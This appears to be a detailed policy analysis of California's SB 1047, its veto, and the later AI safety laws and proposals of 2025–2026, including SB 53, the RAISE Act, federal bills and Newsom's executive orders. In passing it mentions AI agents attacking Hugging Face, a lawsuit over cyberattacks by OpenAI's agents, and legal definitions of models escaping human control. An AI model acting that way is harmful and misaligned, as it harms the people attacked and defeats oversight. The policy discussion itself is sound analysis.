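On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support the bill if the legislature made all the changes it listed, and said it might or might not if the legislature made only some of them.

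Like the bill's supporters, the company expected AI systems capable of catastrophic harm in the near future and thought private companies had too little incentive to prevent that harm. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that developers should have a safety and security protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have a reason to make it work.

Anthropic's main objection was to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It had spent months writing its own safety policy, with its chief executive taking part, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It doubted that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models would do better. It proposed that before a disaster the state should act only against a company that had no safety protocol, ignored or lied about the one it had, or posed an imminent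 catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in but would risk being held liable if a disaster followed.

The letter also replies well to Ball's Macintosh comparison. Anthropic agreed that courts should not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack, since the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But it argued that developers can train a model to refuse to help, so they have a duty that laptop makers lack. This argument is convincing for a model that a company runs itself, but much less so for an open-weight one.

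Wiener accepted much of the list. He told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he believed he had addressed Anthropic's core concerns. Anthropic thought he had gone about halfway.

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though an existing agency and a new board took over some of its work |
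| Limit enforcement before harm to missing, ignored or misrepresented protocols and imminent catastrophe | Large fines needed harm or an imminent threat; injunctions did not |
| Let courts weigh the quality of the protocol | Accepted |
| Remove perjury and uniform pricing | Accepted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a minimum amount of computing |
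| Remove customer checks at data centres | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |
| Protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Broader protection, including contractors |
| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom, this time in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The first benefit it listed was that the bill would stop developers from misleading people about their safety plans or test results, which nothing at the time prevented. Anthropic saw very little downside to this. It expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act by then.

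Anthropic still worried about how officials would use the bill. The state could write binding rules for auditors, auditors had to check compliance with every requirement, and the attorney general could seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Anthropic feared that together these provisions might bring back the prescriptive enforcement it had objected to in July, but thought the burden would probably be manageable if the executive branch was judicious.

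Anthropic had not really changed its mind, since it described the danger in much the same way in both letters and the bill had moved towards its position. Michaël Trazzi, who made a documentary about the bill, gives the less flattering explanation that the company was caught between safety-minded employees who wanted to support the bill and Amazon, which disliked the customer checks. Anthropic did ask Wiener to remove those checks, saying they duplicated federal rules. But it came close to endorsing the bill while they were still in it, so Amazon's wishes cannot have decided the company's position.

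In his letter, Amodei partly blamed the bill's supporters for the opposition, saying they had waited until very late to take burdensome provisions seriously. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, agreed that perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language had helped draw criticism to the bill. Yet removing them won over few opponents. Lin, in *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, observed that most other AI companies seemed to oppose the bill on principle instead of proposing specific changes. Ball had welcomed Anthropic's proposals in August, but after the veto he wrote in Hyperdimensional that Newsom had been wise to reject the bill because it was "biting off more than it could chew".

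### What the polls measured

Both sides cited polls as evidence of public support. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety commissioned David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), according to The American Prospect. Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor of the bill, announced its own survey in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce publicised a poll by the firm Bold Decision, which Rosenblatt summarised in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024).

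The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, ran several more polls, starting with its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July. After critics attacked the survey's wording, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, drafted a new questionnaire with Ball. The results appeared in AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll (2024) | Sample and margin of error | What the question contained | Result |
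|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters, ±3.5 points | Dangers and safeguards, no objections | 77% support |
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians, ±5.2 | Arguments from both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| Bold Decision (Rosenblatt), 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters, ±3.1 | Objections only | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| YouGov (Economic Security Project Action), 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | Dangers and safeguards, no objections | 78% support, 12% oppose |
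| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters, ±3.5 | Arguments from both sides | 62% support, 25% oppose |

Support ranged from 28 to 78 percent, mostly because of how the questions were worded. Bold Decision first told people that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs, then that SB 1047 would make small startups pay "potentially" tens of millions of dollars for not following the orders of state bureaucrats. The bill did not cover small startups in any ordinary sense, and Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill's section on penalties. The question also mentioned a new state agency, and the bill did still include one, the Frontier Model Division, when interviewing began.

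The sponsors' polls leaned the other way. Both described the bill in nearly the same words: a company had to test its AI and add "reasonable safeguards" if the AI could crash the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. Few people would object to those requirements. Californians and Americans in general gave almost identical answers, which suggests that the wording mattered more than anything particular to California. The advertised 80 percent came from a second question, on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill. It had no "not sure" option, according to Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). Opposition rose from 12 to 20 percent when people had to choose.

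The question Ball helped write is the fairest of these. It mentioned audits, the new board, lawsuits by the attorney general, and the fear that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. Mowshowitz pointed out that supporters' 37-point lead was almost the same as the 39-point lead AIPI had found in July, so AIPI's earlier wording had probably not distorted the result much. That seems right, though the legislature amended the bill between the two polls.

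Later questions in the same poll found weaker support. When people chose between the two sides' arguments, supporters led 54 to 28 percent. When the poll named prominent people and groups on each side, with Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton among the supporters and Nancy Pelosi among the critics, the lead narrowed to 48 to 33. The questions were not quite equivalent, but the results suggest that some of the support was shallow.

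Whether voters said they wanted California to act also depended on how the question was worded. Bold Decision asked which level of government was best placed to make AI policy, and 51 percent chose the federal government while 25 percent chose the states. AIPI and Ball asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 47 percent said yes, while 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

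AIPI asked about Anthropic's amendments in its early August *Poll*. In it, 69 percent wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17 percent preferred to hold companies liable only afterwards. Few respondents probably had a settled view on this before they were asked, and Mowshowitz granted that most voters had not thought much about the bill. In July, 47 percent told AIPI that a legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote, so Newsom could ignore the polls at little risk.

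### How claims reached Congress and Pelosi

Trazzi's documentary traces several arguments against the bill from Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying to Fei-Fei Li's op-ed, then to letters from members of Congress, and finally to a statement by Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The dates are consistent with this order. Andreessen Horowitz sent Wiener its long letter on 2 August 2024, and Li's article came out on 6 August. Eight California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August, and Pelosi issued her statement the next day.

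The later links are well documented. Astral Codex Ten reports that both the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement cited Li prominently, and Pelosi called her one of the world's top AI thinkers. From the New World notes that Pelosi also repeated a complaint from the House Science Committee's Democrats that the bill dealt with hypothetical risks and neglected demonstrable ones.

The link between the investors and Li is weaker. The firm had a stake in her company, and she warned that the bill would hurt "little tech", a label the firm also used for the startups it claimed to speak for. Her use of the label suggests she knew the campaign's language, but it does not establish where she got her opinion.

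Not everything in the congressional letters came through this chain. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August, a day after Li's op-ed, so her staff had probably started the letter before the op-ed appeared. According to CalChamber, she objected that the bill largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. An investor hoping for less regulation would be unlikely to suggest those objections, which are closer to the views of academics who consider talk of AI catastrophe a distraction.

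Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo explained their position further in a 19 August letter to the Speaker of the Assembly. They said they had relied on the House Science Committee's expert staff and on fifteen hearings since 2019, and they listed venture capital among the many groups the staff had talked to. They welcomed Wiener's latest amendments, the whistleblower protections and the plan for public computing, but they still wanted the legislature to reject the bill. They thought it would do little against weapons of mass destruction, because someone in another state could release a dangerous model and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials and equipment that such weapons require.

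Critics looked for other motives. The American Prospect counted $4.2 million in career donations to Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna from AI companies, AI investors and software firms whose industry groups opposed the bill, including gifts from their employees. But all three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where any member of Congress would have such donors and many constituents in the industry. In Pelosi's case, people pointed to her husband's purchase of about $2.4 million of Nvidia shares that summer. They also speculated that she wanted to deny Wiener a victory because he might compete with her daughter for her seat. Alexander repeated both theories but called them conspiratorial.

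The letters don't show whether an argument persuaded the politicians who repeated it or supported a position they already held. The documentary is good evidence of where some of the phrases came from, but no member of Congress is on record as favouring the bill before reading Li.

### What Newsom's veto message said

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for the veto. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. It also ignored how people used a model, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Finally, it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

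Newsom's first reason, that the bill left out small models, was almost the reverse of the startups' complaint. They had feared that it would cover small models, and the $100 million floor was there largely to reassure them. Newsom mentioned neither startups nor open-source AI in his message, though Pelosi thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and academia. He also rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments, disagreeing with people who saw no problem to solve and writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

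The bill's supporters did not believe him. Alexander doubted that anyone held the opinion Newsom had expressed about small models. Mowshowitz said a lower threshold obviously would not have made Newsom more likely to sign, and noted that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said he would have welcomed these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. The best evidence against Newsom's stated reason is that the cost floor had been in the text since June, so he had all summer to say it was dangerous.

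Still, Newsom's veto message is more coherent than its critics admitted. If size is a poor guide to danger, a size threshold can burden harmless uses of a large model and miss a dangerous small one. Mowshowitz had complained in June that the cost floor would let increasingly strong models escape the bill. He also quoted Ashwinee Panda, who called the message prescient because developers were learning to transfer the abilities of large models to small ones. But these problems were a reason to amend the threshold, and the veto left models of every size without the bill's requirements.

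Newsom's alternative of regulating high-risk uses was also a poor fit for the harms the bill targeted. Alexander observed that a terrorist group fine-tuning a model would not comply with California's rules on how to use it. The complaint about basic functions was misleading, because the bill's tests applied to the model as a whole. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under it.

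Some of what Newsom did suggests he meant at least part of his veto message. His office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) says he had signed 17 AI bills in 30 days, many of them about particular uses such as deepfakes. One, signed on the day of the veto, required the state to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. He also asked Li and two other experts to help develop guardrails, which led to the report behind SB 53. Ball believed Newsom really wanted more regulation. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), written for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey likewise read the veto as caution.

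But SB 53 makes it harder to believe that the argument about small models decided the veto. Newsom signed SB 53 even though its revenue threshold exempts small developers from its main duties. Either he had changed his mind about regulating only the largest developers, or that had never been his deciding objection.

### Whether lobbying explains the veto

Many supporters thought the real reason for the veto was industry pressure. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributed the veto to a pressure campaign, and Transformer wrote that Newsom had "caved". The journalist Kelsey Piper said Newsom was in the pocket of lobbyists.

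Opponents certainly campaigned for a veto. Besides the donors with ties to Newsom, Y Combinator lobbied formally in California for the first time and hired someone close to him, according to The American Prospect. Senior members of his party publicly asked him to veto the bill. Ball suspected that Newsom vetoed it on a Sunday, during a San Francisco 49ers game, so that few people would notice, but the timing is weak evidence because his deadline was the next day.

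A governor who worried about the industry for his own reasons would have had the same donors, met the same lobbyists and vetoed the bill too, so these facts can't show whether lobbying caused the veto. Mowshowitz listed concern for innovation as one possible motive, alongside lobbying and presidential ambition, and accepted that more than one could be true. Sympathy for an industry also makes a politician easier to lobby. Newsom's earlier remark about a chilling effect makes concern for the industry a more likely motive than concern about small models, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of that concern came from lobbyists.

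## How SB 53, the RAISE Act and later state measures were received

The day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball suggested in Hyperdimensional that the two sides take up the bill's parts one at a time, starting with audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. California did roughly that over the next two years. SB 53 covered transparency and whistleblower protection in 2025, and two laws from September 2026 set standards for auditors.

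Ball had also warned the AI-safety movement not to join people who simply dislike technology in seeking a much broader law. Encode Justice had already recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union to support SB 1047, including some who dismissed the possibility of catastrophe.

The alliance partly formed, but without the result he feared. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, labour and civil society groups backed SB 53 alongside AI-safety groups and Anthropic, yet the bill was much narrower than SB 1047. The risk that Newsom would veto another broad bill probably did more to keep SB 53 narrow than anyone's restraint.

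### From the working group's report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models for the empirical analysis he said SB 1047 lacked. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. The group released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025.

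They advised legislators to consider "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Ball's Macintosh comparison had depended on the same idea. They also argued that companies know the most about what their models can do, and pointed to tobacco firms that had hidden what they knew about cancer. They proposed requiring developers to disclose risks and report incidents, and letting users report incidents voluntarily. They warned against relying on a single threshold, and wanted governments to be able to change both what the thresholds measured and where they were set.

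Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that these recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed. That comparison is fair for published safety plans and outside checks, but as the article also noted, the group hardly discussed legal liability, the main subject of the 2024 argument.

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 and expanded it in July to follow the report. The legislature narrowed it again in September. The table compares the result with SB 1047.

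| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Model trained with over 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations; the main duties also need annual revenue over $500 million |
| **Safety plan** | Published, and had to show reasonable care | Published and followed, with no set standard |
| **Dangerous models** | No release if an unreasonable risk remained | No ban |
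| **Audits** | Every year from 2026 | None |
| **Shutdown** | Required for copies the developer controlled | Not required |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **Largest fine** | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |

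SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A large developer has to explain how it tests for such risks, what would make it act, how it protects its models from theft and whether it uses outside evaluators. The law sets no standard for how good these policies must be, so a developer can comply by honestly describing a weak one.

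The developer must also publish test results when it releases a model, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Ordinary negligence law still applies, and Transformer suggested the published plans might help a jury decide what reasonable care means in the industry. That would restore a little of what SB 1047's liability rule was meant to do.

The September amendments removed audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, a summary of the law by the Australian research centre USSC, still gives the higher fine. The new maximum is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to about $10 million for a first violation involving a model that had just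 passed the bill's $100 million cost threshold, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.

In one respect SB 53 covers more startups than SB 1047 would have, because it has no minimum training cost. Suppose a company with $20 million of revenue spends $80 million training a model with slightly more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 would have exempted it, but under SB 53 it has to report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a short notice with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. These duties are light enough that few startups would have reason to complain. SB 53 also has no duty of care over altered copies, so it does not create the liability that developers of open-weight models had feared.

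### Did the critics change, or did the bill?

Several of SB 1047's best-known opponents accepted SB 53 or even welcomed it.

| | On SB 1047 | On SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dean Ball** | Opposed | Thought it could be worth doing |
| **Anthropic** | Judged that benefits likely outweighed costs | Endorsed |
| **OpenAI** | Opposed | Sought exemptions, then welcomed part of the signed law |
| **Meta** | Opposed | Called it "a positive step" |
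| **Andreessen Horowitz** | Campaigned against it | Praised some provisions, objected to regulating development |
| **Neil Chilson, Abundance Institute** | Signed a letter against it | Did not expect it to obstruct innovation in the short term |
| **Nancy Pelosi** | Opposed | Said it had moved much closer to what critics wanted |
| **Chamber of Progress** | Opposed | Asked for a veto |

Ball, who had recently left a job as an AI adviser in the White House, told Transformer in September 2025 that there was about a 75 percent chance Newsom would sign the bill by the end of the month. He doubted that disclosures about biological risks would make the average American trust AI companies more, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing", especially without federal leadership. He had already favoured reporting requirements for frontier models in 2024. But he was not defending state regulation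 in general, and an email newsletter from Project Liberty, a technology-policy group, describes him as a key figure in the effort to stop states from regulating AI.

SB 53 gave Anthropic most of what it had asked for in July 2024. It allows 15 days for reporting an incident, limits whistleblower protection to direct employees and leaves out customer checks at data centres, as the company had requested. Anthropic had also wanted courts to weigh the quality of a developer's safety plan after a disaster, to give developers a reason to write a good one. SB 53 has no such rule, so the bill Anthropic endorsed was weaker than the one it had proposed.

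Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, quotes Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, who found some "thoughtful provisions" for startups in the law. According to the Times of San Diego (2025), he meant CalCompute, which had also been part of SB 1047. But he repeated an old objection, that regulating how companies develop AI is a mistake and could squeeze out startups and entrench the biggest firms. This is hard to believe, because the law's main duties begin at $500 million of revenue.

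Chilson gave a more practical reason for not worrying much, telling the same reporters that the biggest developers believed their existing documents were "largely what is required". Supporters of SB 1047 had argued similarly in 2024 that it would write existing promises into law. That argument was stronger by the time Newsom signed SB 53, because Transformer reported that most frontier companies, though not Meta, had signed a European code of practice committing them to write safety frameworks and model documentation, although not to publish them in full.

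The removal of the audit requirement is the clearest evidence that the bill had changed more than its critics had. The requirement would not have taken effect for more than four years, but opponents still objected to it, and legislators dropped it to meet their concerns. Li and the other leaders of the working group nevertheless praised SB 53 for moving towards a policy of "trust but verify", in a statement that the Governor of California (2025) published at the signing. Transformer had observed a few weeks earlier that, without audits, the bill was more "trust" than "verify", because officials would depend on company insiders to learn that a developer was ignoring its own plan.

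Wiener had also handled the companies differently. He wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 asking for their views, and Project Liberty reported that most executives stayed neutral. This may have helped, but the companies also had much less to object to by then. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, thought SB 53 might be the most both sides could agree on at that time.

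The Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, remained opposed. Transformer reported that companies were complaining mostly to Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. They objected to needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," said Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored both bills. His frustration is understandable, but a group that opposes state rules on principle has no reason to accept a mild one.

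### Three versions of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 had taken its final form. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the version it passed would have required developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. It would also have barred them from releasing models that posed certain risks, which made it the closest of the new state bills to SB 1047. But it omitted SB 1047's liability rules, as did SB 53 and a similar bill in Michigan.

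Zoe Lofgren, the California congresswoman who had opposed SB 1047, called New York's RAISE Act "over the top". She told the Times of San Diego in the autumn that many in the industry considered SB 53 a substantial improvement on it. Her preference is easy to explain from the texts, because SB 53 did not stop anyone from releasing a model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier*, published by an association of privacy professionals, says New York and California had initially disagreed over definitions, obligations and penalties. Legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026, and Hochul signed it in March. IAPP considered the amended law neatly aligned with California's, though some differences remained. New York therefore seems to have dropped the provision that most resembled SB 1047.

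Illinois enacted a third law, based on the other two, in mid-2026, according to *State AI Safety Laws* by the accounting firm KPMG. KPMG thought that laws this similar might become a national standard in practice. Large developers can use much of the same safety documentation in all three states.

By then the laws had a defender among free-market think tanks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which John Bailey wrote in October, called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. Bailey was writing about the amended RAISE Act, so his approval does not contradict Lofgren's complaint about the original.

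Others objected to all of these laws because they came from individual states, so a more moderate state law would not have satisfied these critics. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Adam Thierer accused California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the rest of the country. Thierer had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047 that R Street and Abundance Institute staff supported.

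### Why the argument turned to a patchwork of state laws

ITIF and the National Venture Capital Association had already complained about inconsistent state rules when they argued against SB 1047. The complaint became more important in 2025, partly because SB 53 had few costly provisions left to attack. Congress was also considering a moratorium on state AI laws, which gave opponents a realistic way to stop all such bills at once. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that Congress had removed the moratorium from a budget bill before the Senate passed the bill that summer. MultiState was then tracking 1,071 state bills related to AI.

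In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 partly met this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of some of the law's requirements, but only if the federal standard is at least as strict. A company's private agreement with an agency would not seem to qualify. The policy researcher Miles Brundage called it "very disingenuous" of OpenAI to appeal to federal leadership when the company had never set out principles for federal regulation.

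President Trump took up the argument in an executive order in December 2025. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* summarises the order as warning that 50 different regulatory regimes would make compliance harder, especially for startups. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still took effect on 1 January 2026.

The patchwork argument is a poor one against the frontier laws, which three states have written in much the same way. New York's original bill might have created a conflict, but its legislature fixed that within months. The argument is reasonable for AI laws in general. A startup that sells a hiring tool across the country may well face conflicting rules on discrimination, disclosure and record-keeping, but the frontier laws do not apply to it.

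In June 2026, members of Congress circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. A LessWrong post, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, explains that it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws on the development of any AI model, while letting them keep their laws on how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents to a federal centre and undergo audits twice a year. The draft's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of revenue were in the same range as SB 53's, but it required the audits that California had dropped.

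*Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the draft act could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Supporters of a single, demanding national standard could have backed the draft, but people who wanted less regulation had to decide whether overriding state laws was worth accepting federal audits.

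Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's core on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, according to another LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*. By December Trahan had revised it without Obernolte formally on board, and two stronger proposals had joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three:

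| | Main power over frontier models | Who tests them |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent organisations |
| **MONITOR Act** | Government must approve a model before release | Independent organisations |
| **SAFE AI Act** | Government sets safety standards, can block releases and can limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

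All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It had one Republican backer, and most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. All three bills would go further than SB 1047, which did not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. A commentator who opposed SB 1047 because they considered frontier safety a federal job could consistently support one of these bills, but would have to accept much more regulation than California had proposed.

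The White House had also changed course. For months it had dismissed national-security risks from AI while trying to override state safety laws. Bullock traces the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, the administration was in effect already approving models before release, and a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

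### Political money and Wiener's election

In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz put money into a new political committee called Leading the Future, which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman also supported. The firm preferred federal rules and had criticised state regulation for more than a year. Meta started its own committee for California. Transformer described the committees' purpose as discouraging AI regulation. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reported that some of the industry's largest companies had put millions into a late counteroffensive around SB 53. The spending fits with the companies' public silence, since a committee can influence legislators without attacking a bill by name.

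Supporters of AI safeguards also have a committee, Public First, which Anthropic has helped to fund and which backs candidates who favour regulation. Hashim and colleagues expected spending on AI in the 2028 elections to far exceed that in the 2026 midterms. Such spending makes public statements a less complete guide to what either side wants, because a company can call a signed law a positive step and still pay to prevent the next one.

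In November 2026, San Francisco voters elected Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to the congressional seat Pelosi was leaving. He will take part in the federal debate that his opponents said should replace his bill. Voters weigh many issues in a congressional election, so his victory is weak evidence of what they thought of SB 1047.

### Newsom's orders of 2026

Newsom issued two AI orders in 2026. One of them, the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), of 30 March, concerns what the state buys and is meant to use its purchasing power to shape the market. According to DLA Piper (2026), the order led to new certification requirements for state contractors. The R Street Institute criticised it. Ball had attacked the same approach in 2024, complaining that would-be contractors already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

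The 18 September order on frontier safety followed the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency, which would have overseen SB 1047, until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. It asked the agency to consider placing independent evaluators inside the companies, checking companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and extending incident reports to cover loss of control. It imposed none of these measures on developers, because a governor would generally need the legislature to do that.

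The order also brought forward work on two laws Newsom had signed earlier that month. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models, and the state must publish its criteria by May 2027. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, and the state must start work on it by December 2027. *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost, points out that neither law requires a developer to hire an assessor or auditor.

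Newsom's office slightly overstated the order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) said that one proposal would have outside organisations write companies' safety plans, but in the order itself Newsom asked only about having them verify the plans.

Four outside experts advised on the recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November. They included Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI law and alignment at Johns Hopkins. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises their main proposals, and a CalMatters story that Lost Coast Outpost republished, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026), gave more detail.

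The proposals would bring back much of SB 1047 and go well beyond it. SB 1047 would have let developers write their own safety plans, whereas the proposals would have the state set baseline standards. The state would also license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that they did not have to please their clients. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, rather than the 72 in SB 1047. The proposals would restore the whistleblower protection for contractors that SB 53 had left out. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, which SB 1047 did not mention.

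The shutdown proposal is the most striking reversal. In 2024 the R Street Institute wrongly claimed that SB 1047 would let a state office use a kill switch at its sole discretion. The 2026 proposal is much closer to that description, because officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to contain its model. Such an order would still be far more useful for models on a company's own computers than for downloaded copies.

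These proposals partly support Zvi Mowshowitz's warning that opponents of SB 1047 would like the alternative less. They came after a series of alarming incidents and are stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed. But California already had a mild law by then, SB 53, and it did not prevent demand for a harsher one. Mowshowitz could reply that SB 53 was too weak to be a fair test, since it did not require a report of the main incident.

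Bailey's case for transparency as a starting point suggests that progress-oriented commentators would likely object that state standards could quickly go out of date. The experts tried to address this by referring to national and international standards, but officials would still have to decide when to change California's own. In 2024, Ball raised a related worry that an inexpert regulator would give in to groups whose jobs AI threatened. The power to license auditors and order shutdowns would give officials much more discretion than SB 1047's board would have had.

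Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 working group, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would commit to outside monitoring. In the same week as the recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. The case may help show how much liability existing law already imposes, a question Ball and Mowshowitz had argued about in 2024.

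California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them. Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".
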